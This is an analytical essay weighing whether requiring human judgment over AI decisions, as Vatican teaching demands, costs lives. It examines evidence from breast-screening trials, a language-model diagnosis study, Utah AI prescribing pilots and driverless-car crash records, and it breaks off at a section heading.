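# Does insisting on human judgment cost lives? The outcome-based objection to religious limits on delegating decisions to AI

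## The argument from avoidable deaths and the teaching it challenges

Software now helps make decisions that only people used to make, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, whether a defendant may go home before trial, or when a car should brake. Several religious authorities teach that human beings must make certain grave decisions about persons themselves and may not hand them to a machine (the non-delegation teaching). Critics reply with the outcome objection, which holds that requiring human judgment is wrong wherever it leads to more deaths or injuries than relying on a more accurate algorithm would. This objection has particular force for believers because it builds on duties that Judaism, Christianity and Islam all teach, to heal the sick and to rescue people in danger.

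Between April 2021 and June 2022, a breast-screening programme in Sweden ran ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which radiologists and a commercial AI program read the mammograms of 54,991 women. When either of two radiologists or the program flagged an image, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to call the woman back for further tests. Both radiologists passed one 55-year-old woman's mammogram as normal, and only the program flagged it. The radiologists who discussed it called her back, and doctors found a 9-millimetre invasive tumour in her left breast and cancer in a lymph node, according to *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

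Few women in her position were recalled. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues report that the panel recalled 14.2% of the women whom a single radiologist had flagged, but only 4.6% of those whom the program alone had flagged. Yet among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the program alone had cancer, against 3.4% of those flagged by one radiologist. A critic will see this as a case of good warnings lost to a human check, an arrangement in which a person must approve, or may override, each output of an algorithm before it takes effect.

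The figures support less than that. The panel acted on about one flag in 22 and presumably picked the most suspicious images, so we can infer little from the 22% about the women it sent home. Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge that the program may have flagged images whose signs are less obvious to a radiologist, and when they published, they had not yet counted the cancers found later among women the panel had cleared. Recalling everyone flagged by the program alone would also have meant about twenty times as many recalls in that group, many of them probably false alarms. The 55-year-old was diagnosed because the program picked out her image and a panel of radiologists agreed to act on it.

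### What the Vatican texts reserve to human beings

The strictest statement of the non-delegation teaching is in paragraph 74 of *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025. The paragraph begins with health workers' responsibility for their patients, which obliges them to use all their skill and intelligence, and concludes that decisions about treatment "must always remain with the human person and should never be delegated to AI".

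The reasons for this concern who can answer for a decision and have little to do with accuracy. The Vatican departments hold in paragraph 39 that only the human being is a moral agent, someone who acts freely, listens to conscience and accepts the consequences. They add in paragraph 44 that only persons have full moral causality, so humans must bear ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI. In paragraph 46 they adopt Pope Francis's distinction that a machine makes a technical choice from criteria or statistics, while people "in their hearts are capable of deciding". A program that halved its error rate would still not be a moral agent in this sense, so improving the machines cannot by itself refute the teaching. A critic has to show that something outweighs it.

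The *Statement for the International Congress AI and Medicine* (2025) repeats the sentence from paragraph 74. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's academy for bioethics, and FIAMC, the international federation of Catholic doctors' associations, wrote the statement for a congress in Rome that November. They go further in one respect, since they want AI to stay subordinate to the physician's clinical reasoning and physicians to question its recommendations every time. They also warn doctors against letting impressive results hypnotise them, which is a warning about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate scrutiny.

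Pope Leo XIV took up the theme in May 2026 in an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from the pope and carries more authority than a note from Vatican departments. In paragraph 105 he writes that "responsibility must be clearly defined at every stage", from the people who design a system to those who rely on it for concrete decisions. In paragraph 106 he defends caution, describing prudence, rigorous evaluation and "at times, a slower pace in adopting AI" as an exercise of responsible care for the human family. Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) presents this passage as an answer to executives who resist restrictions.

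Paragraph 106 almost directly opposes the outcome objection, since the critic counts the deaths that delay causes and the pope presents delay as a form of care. Both can be right, about different systems or about the same system at different times. A year of testing saves lives if it exposes a dangerous flaw, but a further year of delay after the evidence has become good leads to deaths that adoption would have prevented. Paragraph 106 supports a slower pace, but nothing in it rules out adopting a system once it has passed testing.

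The passages differ in what they forbid and how strongly. Paragraph 74 contains the word "never", but only about the treatment of patients. Paragraph 94 of *Antiqua et nova* advises caution about delegating to algorithms that judge people by their past behaviour, and insists on leaving room for mercy, a theme Leo returns to in his paragraphs 102 and 103. Extending the "never" to a driverless car requires an argument beyond these passages.

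### The objection, premise by premise

Against the teaching, the outcome objection runs as follows.

1. On the task in question the machine errs less often than people doing the same task under comparable conditions (the human benchmark).
2. The human check removes some of this gain, because people override the machine when it is right more often than they correct it when it is wrong.
3. Some of the errors that result kill or injure people.
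4. Those who run the system, or who make the rules for it, have a duty to prevent such harm when they can.
5. No weightier duty forbids them to prevent it by dropping the human check.

Therefore they do wrong if they insist on the check.

The first three premises are factual, and whether they are true depends on the task. They might hold for reading mammograms but not for assessing a confused patient in an emergency room. So the objection is at most an argument against requiring a human check on tasks where someone has shown that the machine does better without one.

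Few religious authorities would dispute the fourth premise in general terms. *Antiqua et nova* describes health professionals as "guardians and servants of human life" (paragraph 71) and presents the Good Samaritan as their model. People could still disagree about how far the duty reaches, for instance whether a bishop or regulator who writes a rule is in the same position as a doctor who leaves a sick person untreated.

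The teaching conflicts with the objection at the fifth premise. Paragraph 41 states that the means are ethically significant as well as the ends, and paragraph 47 describes responsibility as a care for others that goes beyond "accounting for results achieved". Someone who accepts this can consistently grant the first four premises and deny the conclusion. But this position has a drawback, and how serious it is depends on how many people die.

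### Counting the deaths

The usual calculation multiplies three quantities:

avoidable deaths = N × (e₁ − e₂) × f

Here N is the number of cases, e₁ is the error rate under the present arrangement, and e₂ is the rate under the alternative. f is the chance that an error is fatal or, more strictly, that it kills someone whom a correct decision would have saved, since some patients die of their disease however early a doctor finds it.

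The comparison is between three arrangements: a human decides alone, a human decides with the machine's output in view, or the machine decides alone. The second includes every kind of human check. The example is an invented region whose hospitals read 200,000 chest scans a year, and where one dangerous miss in 20 leads to a death. All the figures in the table are made up for illustration.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Dangerous misses per 1,000 scans | Misses a year | Deaths a year |
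|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 10 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Human with machine | 8 | 1,600 | 80 |
| Machine alone | 7 | 1,400 | 70 |

In this region, giving the program to the doctors saves 20 lives a year, and then removing the doctors saves another 10. The critic blames the human check for those 10 deaths. But if only one figure changed, and doctors with the program missed 6 in 1,000 rather than 8, deaths under that arrangement would fall to 60, and removing the doctors would add 10 deaths instead of preventing 10.

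So the verdict depends on a difference of one or two misses in a thousand scans, which is hard to measure. A trial that randomly assigned scans to two arrangements would need more than 100,000 scans in each group to tell a rate of 7 per 1,000 from a rate of 8 with ordinary statistical confidence. Where the evidence comes from a few hundred test cases, the critic may well be right about the direction of the effect, but any estimate of the number of deaths is close to a guess.

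The formula also treats all errors as equally dangerous, and they may not be. If the program tended to miss more aggressive disease, so that 8% of its misses were fatal instead of 5%, its 1,400 misses would cause 112 deaths, compared with 100 from the doctors' 2,000 misses. Each arrangement therefore needs its own value of f, and estimating it requires following patients for years. False alarms need a separate count because they lead to needless biopsies and sometimes to needless treatment.

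The total number of deaths also doesn't show who dies. Paragraph 75 of *Antiqua et nova* warns that systemic errors in health-care AI can multiply and turn individual injustices into social inequality. If a region relies on one program instead of 50 radiologists with partly different blind spots, every patient is exposed to the same blind spots. The program could reduce deaths overall and still concentrate the remaining ones among patients whom its training data represented badly. That would raise an objection of justice that a lower total does not answer, but the objection gives no reason to prefer doctors whose own errors may cluster in the same groups.

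### A weak form and a strong form

The table separates two demands that arguments about AI and human judgment often treat as one. The weak form of the outcome objection is that people must use the machine's help where this reduces deaths, and the strong form is that the human check must be removed.

The weak form of the argument depends on the human making fewer errors with the machine than without it. The strong form depends on the machine alone making fewer errors than the human who uses it. The result that usually makes headlines, that the machine alone makes fewer errors than the human alone, establishes neither. A program can outperform doctors and still perform worse than doctors who use it. Conversely, a program that is worse than doctors overall can help them if it errs on different patients, because each can then catch some of what the other misses. The Swedish woman's mammogram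 is an example, since one correct flag was enough to help her, whatever the program's average error rate.

Many people in medical computing long expected c to be the lowest of the three rates. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a short article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, calls this expectation the fundamental theorem of informatics. The article reports contrary results in which AI systems alone can outperform people with access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks. But it cautions that such studies isolate reasoning, as a licensing examination does, and that many participants had never used advanced generative AI before.

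The Vatican texts are compatible with the weak form of the argument. Paragraph 72 of *Antiqua et nova* welcomes AI that assists diagnosis and brings good care to isolated or marginalised patients. In the Vatican's congress statement, the Academy and the doctors' federation call for AI to support diagnostic accuracy and improve outcomes. These passages permit doctors to use such tools, whereas the weak form would require them to use the better tool. But paragraph 74 obliges doctors to exercise all their skill and intelligence, and a Catholic critic could reasonably argue that a doctor who ignores a reliable warning system fails to meet that obligation.

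It is less clear where the prohibition begins. Paragraph 74 covers decisions about treatment, and a decision that a mammogram is normal comes before any treatment. Suppose a program cleared the least suspicious images and no radiologist ever saw them. On a narrow reading, the program would only be sorting images, but on a wider one it would be deciding that thousands of women get no further care, which is effectively a decision about treatment. The congress statement favours the wider reading because it demands that AI stay subordinate to the physician's reasoning. The choice of reading matters a good deal because nearly everyone who defends the strong form has such tasks in mind.

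The best-known recent defence of the strong form is secular. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone at a task, adding a person to correct it will probably make care worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). In one trial they cite, patients with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI. The median patient reached the right dose in 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary physician care. Setting an insulin dose is a treatment decision on any reading of paragraph 74,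 so the Vatican's ban would apply if software set the dose and no clinician was answerable for it.

The four acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, and that physicians still matched or beat the AI in a few studies since 2024, according to Medical Economics. Two of them also have a financial interest in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. This is a reason to want the same result from researchers without such interests, though it does not make the argument wrong. The strong form of the argument also faces practical obstacles. According to a summary on the medical reference service epocrates, regulation and liability still assume a supervising human, and insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician.

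Physicians have replied in two ways, and neither reply fully supports the religious teaching. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, accepts that AI will eventually learn to turn a messy real-life case into an accurate summary of the problem. He objects that the essay neglects what physicians bring to patients beyond diagnosis and the choice of treatment. Paragraph 73 of *Antiqua et nova* makes a similar point about the loneliness of patients left to interact with a machine. This is a good argument for keeping a doctor at the bedside, but a weaker one for letting that doctor override the AI, since a person can explain, comfort and accompany without deciding the dose.

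The other reply comes from the American Medical Association, whose chief executive, John Whyte, defended the human check in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026): "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop." He limits the claim to the present state of the technology, and enough good trials could in principle change his mind. The Vatican attaches no such condition to its "always" and "never". Catholic defenders may also dispute the error rates, and on many tasks they will have good grounds to. But if the rates one day matched those in the invented region, they would still have to explain what outweighs ten deaths a year.

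## Diagnosis: whether machines now err less than doctors

The outcome objection starts from the premise that a machine errs less often than people doing the same task. Some of the strongest medical evidence for this comes from a study published in *Science* in April 2026, which compared an OpenAI language model with hundreds of doctors. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, ran five experiments on written cases and a sixth on the records of real emergency patients. The model worked without a doctor throughout, so the study mainly compares the machine alone with the human alone.

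Brodeur and colleagues' figures describe models from late 2024, which are now old. The researchers tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1 released that September, on the written cases, and o1 itself, released that December, on the emergency records. They note that newer models have replaced o1-preview and expect these to do as well or better. That seems likely, but they didn't test it.

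### The written cases

The hardest cases were real ones from the clinicopathological conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which researchers have used to test diagnostic software since the 1950s. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 cases and put it first in 52%. On 101 of these cases, it did better than doctors whose answers had been recorded in earlier research. It also chose the right next test in 87.5% of 136 cases and an unhelpful one in 1.5%.

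The journal had already published these cases, so the model's training data might have included the answers. To check, the researchers compared cases from before and after October 2023, when the training data ended. The model found the diagnosis in 79.8% of the older cases and 73.5% of the newer ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is reassuring, but only about the last year of cases came after the cut-off, too small a sample to rule out a modest drop.

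The table gives the other written results. Residents are doctors still in specialist training, and attending physicians have completed it. GPT-4 is an older OpenAI model. The doctors' answers come from earlier studies of the same cases.

| Task | Cases | o1-preview | Doctors | Statistically clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing up diagnostic reasoning | 20, in four stages each | Perfect score on 78 of 80 | Attending physicians 28 of 80, residents 16 of 72 | Yes |
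| Listing diagnoses too dangerous to miss | 18 | Median 92% of them | Not significantly lower | No |
| Choosing the next steps in care | 5 | Median 89% | Median 34%, or 41% with GPT-4 | Yes |
| Diagnosing cases never released to the public | 6 | Median 97% | Median 74%, or 76% with GPT-4 | No, but close |
| Estimating the probability of a disease before and after a test | 5 | Similar to GPT-4 | Much more varied estimates | Clear advantage on one heart case |

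Brodeur and colleagues write in their summary that the model outperformed doctors in all experiments, but some of these rows don't support a claim that strong. One of the widest gaps is in writing up the reasoning, where the marking scheme rewards thorough documentation. A doctor who reaches the right diagnosis in a terse note loses marks without harming anyone. The second row matters most for a question about deaths, because it covers the diseases that kill when a doctor overlooks them. The model had no clear advantage there, and the researchers list this among their study's limitations. But with only 18 cases, they could have missed a real advantage.

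### Seventy-six emergency patients

The sixth experiment used patients from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a large teaching hospital in Boston. According to an earlier version of the study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the researchers randomly selected 80 patients from a two-week period who had come to the emergency room and were then admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. The final analysis covers 76. One of the hospital's patients had lupus, an autoimmune disease, and the model got the case right, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

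The researchers took the text of each record at triage (when a nurse decides how soon a doctor must see the patient), at the emergency doctor's examination, and at admission. For each stage, o1 and two attending physicians in internal medicine received the same text and listed up to five possible diagnoses.

Two other physicians had read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and settled the final diagnosis. They then scored every list from 0 to 5, where 4 or 5 meant that it contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it. They weren't told who had written each list, and software had put all the lists into the same format. Asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a machine, one scorer answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%, so they could hardly have favoured the machine knowingly. But they gave the same score to only 54% of the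 lists, which means the scores involve a good deal of judgment.

| Moment | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The percentages are the share of patients whose list scored 4 or 5. At triage, the model's lists scored that high for 51 of the 76 patients, and the two physicians' lists did for 42 and 38. By admission, the model led the better physician by only two patients. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two moments.

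The machine erred less on this task, but the task was narrower than an emergency doctor's work. The physicians could not see or hear the patients, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that doctors routinely use such cues as how distressed a patient sounds. A defender of human judgment can fairly say that the comparison left out part of what doctors are good at. A critic can answer that some doctors work from text alone, for example when they give a second opinion on a record, and that the comparison was fair for that work.

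The model also depended on people more than the phrase "machine alone" suggests. At triage it used a nurse's notes, which included a presumptive diagnosis, and later it used the emergency doctor's findings and reasoning. A hospital that removed those people would also lose the notes the model used.

The study is also limited because the researchers included only patients who were admitted to the hospital. One of the worst mistakes in an emergency room is to send home a patient who is about to become critically ill, and the sample leaves out all such patients. For the same reason, it doesn't show how often o1 would suspect a serious illness in someone with a minor one.

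Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency experiment a proof of concept. They point out that emergency staff mostly have to decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, and that naming the disease matters less. The study scored lists of diagnoses and did not measure whether patients would have lived longer. The researchers conclude that trials with real patients are urgently needed.

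### A trial that followed the patients

MASAI, a randomized trial of breast screening in Sweden, assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University. MASAI therefore compared radiologists who had the program's help with radiologists who didn't, and did not test the program alone.

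In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) counted interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The number of interval cancers is a closer proxy for deaths than a score on test cases is, because it counts women whose disease surfaced after they had been told that all was well.

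Women screened with AI support had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 per 1,000 without it, according to HealthDay (2026). The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives group sizes of 53,043 and 52,872, so about 82 and 93 women had interval cancers. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was worse than standard screening by more than a set margin. The results showed that it was not, but they did not show that it was better on this measure. ecancer reports a 12% reduction, but a difference of 11 women between groups of this size could easily arise by chance. Confirming a real 12% reduction would require nearly 600,000 women in each group by the usual statistical standards.

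The evidence on detection is firmer. Epocrates reports that radiologists without AI caught 73.8% of the cancers found at screening or in the interval afterwards, while those with AI caught a significantly larger share. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who had no cancer. AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work. Where radiologists are scarce, this may matter more for patients than the gain in accuracy, since a screening programme could see more women with the same staff.

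### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has moved towards letting software act without a doctor. In January 2026 the state made an agreement with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The software checks the earlier prescription and asks about side effects and changes in health. It may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a treatment, change a dose or supply controlled substances.

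The plan withdraws human review in steps. Doctors first approve every renewal, for 250 patients according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). They then check 10% of cases, and later a random sample. In July, Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated renewals, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). But in October a doctor still had to approve each one, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). So far, Doctronic has tested doctors working with a machine, although news reports often present the pilot as a machine prescribing alone.

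During the first five months of Doctronic's Utah pilot, its AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A second doctor reviewed the disputed renewals, and in about 3% of cases neither doctor found the renewal appropriate. The AI passed the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor, and the doctors thought it was too cautious in 31% of those. The data come from Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has begun an independent review.

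Agreement rates like these can't test the objection's first premise. They treat the doctor's opinion as the right answer, so software can at best match the doctors, and it is counted as wrong whenever it is right and the doctor is wrong. The same problem affects an earlier Doctronic study, in which the AI reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four of five remote urgent-care cases, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

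Three months into the pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office adds that it does not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Even if all 250 patients in the first stage were unharmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2% by the statistical rule of three, and that would be the rate with a doctor checking every case.

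Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Americans' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year, and that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription. Taken at face value, those figures put the deaths from friction at 37,500 a year. But Pavelle counts patients who can't afford the drug as part of that friction, and faster renewals won't help them. His argument also differs from the outcome objection because it doesn't require the machine to err less than a doctor. Somewhat less accurate software might still save lives if patients would otherwise run out of blood-pressure tablets.

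The American College of Physicians replies that a doctor may notice a worsening disease or a complication of the drug when a patient requests a refill. Both effects are plausible and work in opposite directions. Which is larger depends on how many patients now go without their medicine and how many complications doctors find at renewal, and the pilot has not yet measured either. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the agreement only after the state had made it, called for the pilot's suspension.

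A newer Utah pilot goes further by letting an app write a patient's first prescription. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla Health's app has prescribed acne treatments since 5 October 2026. Doctors approve the prescriptions of the first 100 patients in advance. After that, the pilot will test the app alone, with doctors reviewing prescriptions only after it sends them. A doctor will review them weekly for the next 400 patients, then check at least 10% once a month. But the pilot covers just eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so even a perfect record would provide almost no evidence about whether AI prescribing saves lives.

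This problem is likely to be general. Regulators sensibly first test AI without a doctor where mistakes do the least harm, so evidence about deaths will probably come last. Companies also exclude high-risk patients. In another Utah pilot, Legion Health's software renews psychiatric drugs but refers patients to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. This is a good precaution, but it leaves the software with lower-risk patients, so a simple comparison with doctors would overstate how well it performs.

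### Why a better diagnosis need not prevent a death

A critic might apply the formula for avoidable deaths to the Boston triage figures. The error rate falls from about 45% for the better physician to 33% for o1, or nearly 120 fewer wrong lists per 1,000 admitted patients. To estimate deaths, we also need f, the chance that such an error is fatal. Nobody measured it, and at triage it may be very small. By admission, the same physician's error rate had fallen to 21% because examinations and tests had supplied the missing information, so a wrong list at triage leads to a death only if it delays treatment the patient needs in the hours before admission.

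Over-diagnosis can also raise a program's score without saving anyone. Doctors use the word for finding a real disease that would never have harmed the patient, such as a tumour that grows so slowly that she dies of something else. The MASAI control figures imply about 262 cancers found at screening and 93 found in the interval afterwards. Suppose a program had found 80 additional harmless cancers and prevented none of the 93. The share caught at screening would have risen from 73.8% to nearly 79%, and the only effect on those 80 women would have been needless treatment. ecancer reports fewer aggressive and advanced cancers in MASAI's AI group over the following two years, which is some evidence that the extra detection was not all over-diagnosis. Longer follow-up would be needed to tell how much of it helped.

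Missed disease and false alarms also harm patients in different ways, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. If the AI in MASAI had cleared 97.5% of healthy women rather than 98.5%, the programme would have recalled about 530 more of them unnecessarily, in exchange for perhaps 11 fewer interval cancers. Some people would accept that exchange and others wouldn't, because the choice depends on values as well as measurement. The Boston scoring did not count false alarms. A list with the right diagnosis and four frightening wrong ones could get full marks, although a doctor who pursued all five might order risky tests for diseases the patient did not have.

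The conference cases are hard, and o1-preview did well on them, which counts against the common, simple claim that machines fail with unusual patients. Machines may have more difficulty with patients whose records are incomplete or misleading. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the results may overstate how well the model would do with messy data, because clinicians had selected and tidied many of the written cases. An average over 76 patients can also hide poor results in a small group, such as patients who could not explain their symptoms to the nurse.

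Software can also do worse in hospitals other than the ones where it was developed, because the patients differ and the staff order tests and keep records differently. A well-documented example is a program that the medical-records company Epic supplied to American hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the program gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

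The failure of Epic's program shows that a developer's figures may not hold at another hospital. It doesn't predict how o1 would do elsewhere, because Epic's program was far simpler than a language model. But the emergency patients in the study by Brodeur and colleagues all came from one hospital, and the researchers acknowledge that performance may vary by location.

### What can be claimed about lives

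The objection's first premise, that machines err less than doctors, holds for some medical tasks. Given the text of a record, a 2024 model named the right disease more often than two experienced physicians did, and its successors probably do better. A critic can also claim that screening with AI support catches more breast cancers than two radiologists do without it, with no increase in false alarms. It is reasonable to expect this to save some lives, but the MASAI trial did not show that it does. The trial's result supports only the weak form of the objection, in which people must accept the machine's help.

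To support the strong form of the objection, a critic must show that a machine leaves patients better off when no doctor approves its decisions. The insulin trial that Emanuel and his co-authors cite comes closer to this than MASAI or the Boston experiment, but it measured the number of days to the right dose. Doctors have so far approved all of Doctronic's renewals, and Nolla's app treats acne. None of this evidence shows how many deaths the Vatican's rule on treatment decisions causes, and anyone who gives a number has guessed the value of f. Defenders of the rule also can't conclude from this evidence that the number is zero.

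## Driving: what the crash records of driverless cars show

Driverless taxis provide a long record of software acting without a person approving each decision, on a task where mistakes can kill. The medical evidence includes no such record. The usable part of the driving record comes from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Other operators must also report their crashes, but only Waymo publishes how far its cars travel with nobody at the wheel, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. The Vatican texts don't extend their "never" to cars, so the case for requiring a human driver has to rest on safety or on a moral objection to machines that kill.

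### How to compare a fleet with human drivers

Researchers compare crashes per mile, because a growing fleet can have more crashes even if it drives better. Crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 while the number per million miles fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Waymo supplies the mileage figures, and the crash counts come from reports that the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required since 2021. For human drivers, researchers use police records and official estimates of miles driven in the same areas, and leave out freeways.

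The crash records of driverless cars and human drivers can't be compared directly. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. People, IIHS notes, leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported. Waymo therefore compares only crashes in which somebody was hurt or an airbag went off, and raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported cases. It doesn't make this correction for serious injuries, so that comparison probably understates its cars' relative safety a little.

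A fair comparison counts crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile, because a collision between two human-driven cars puts two vehicles into the human record. Waymo gives the national rates for 2022 as 3.3 crashed vehicles and 1.9 crashes per million miles. Using the second number would make the driverless cars look almost twice as bad as they are. Waymo also weights the human rate towards the districts where its cars drive most, since crowded streets have more crashes than quiet ones.

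### The record on injuries

The main peer-reviewed study, by Waymo's own researchers, is Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles up to the end of January 2025. It found statistically significant reductions, compared with human drivers, in crashes with any injury, with an airbag deployment and with a suspected serious injury. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent, with a margin of error from 87% to 99%, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers. *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments*, from the trade site eWeek, gives the reduction in suspected serious injuries as 85%.

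On its public dashboard, Waymo applies the same methods to 271.3 million miles through June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 instead of 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, a reduction of 841. Journal referees have reviewed the method, but these newer figures are the company's own.

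Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) also found a lower crash rate for driverless cars in *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study that no journal has yet reviewed. They read the crash reports one by one and counted the crashes for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymos were involved in 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The study was done outside Waymo but relied on the company for the mileage.

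The table compares the two sets of injury figures. Each cell gives injury crashes per million miles, first for Waymo and then for human drivers.

| City | Waymo's dashboard, to June 2026 | Teoh and colleagues, to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 against 1.95 | 0.25 against 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 against 6.71 | 0.31 against 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 against 2.49 | 0.39 against 1.73 |
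| Austin | 0.52 against 3.25 | 0 against 1.42 |

The human rate for San Francisco is five times as high in the first column as in the second. Part of the gap comes from the correction for unreported injuries. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo weights its human rate towards the busy streets its cars serve. Comparing Waymo's 0.67 with the lower human rate of 1.27 gives a reduction of 47% instead of 90%, but this is unfair to Waymo, whose figure includes minor injuries that Teoh and colleagues left out and whose cars drive in the busier districts. Waymo's rate therefore seems to be lower than that of human drivers, but how much lower depends a good deal on the choice of benchmark.

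### Why the record is weaker on deaths

Teoh and colleagues give what we need to estimate how many deaths to expect. Human drivers in the four urban areas had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, again without freeways. Applied to Waymo's distance, that gives:

(4,895 ÷ 222 billion) × 271.3 million ≈ 6

Human drivers covering the same distance would therefore have been in about six fatal crashes. Slightly fewer deaths would be attributable to them, because some of those crashes would also have involved other drivers. Even if Waymos had been in no fatal crashes, they would have prevented at most about six deaths so far.

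Few fatal Waymo crashes have occurred, though the exact number is a little uncertain. Teoh and colleagues found none up to the end of 2024. Federal data for June 2025 to May 2026 contain one, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a report on the news site Tucson.com. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after an oncoming car hit him. Neither count covers the first five months of 2025. But the dashboard's serious-injury total includes deaths, so there can have been at most about three fatal crashes through June 2026, excluding any for which Waymo couldn't obtain a police report. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). That crash falls outside the cities and period the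 dashboard covers.

If Waymos were exactly as deadly as human drivers and we expected six fatal crashes, we'd see three or fewer about 15% of the time and one or none only about 2% of the time. But six is a rough estimate and may be too high. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, and crashes on slow roads kill fewer people. If we expected four fatal crashes, we'd see one or none 9% of the time. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to report on deaths separately. If it has had three fatal crashes, it would need about 400 million miles, with no further deaths, before the usual statistical test could distinguish its fatal-crash rate from the human one.

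The cars are probably less deadly than human drivers. Chance can't explain 3 serious crashes where we expected 58, and it would be strange if cars that seriously injure so few people killed as many as human drivers do. This is still an inference, because it assumes that the cars' rare failures are no more lethal than ordinary human ones. For the earlier formula for avoidable deaths, the driving record gives good values for the error rates and a plausible guess for f.

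### Which drivers, which roads and how much human help

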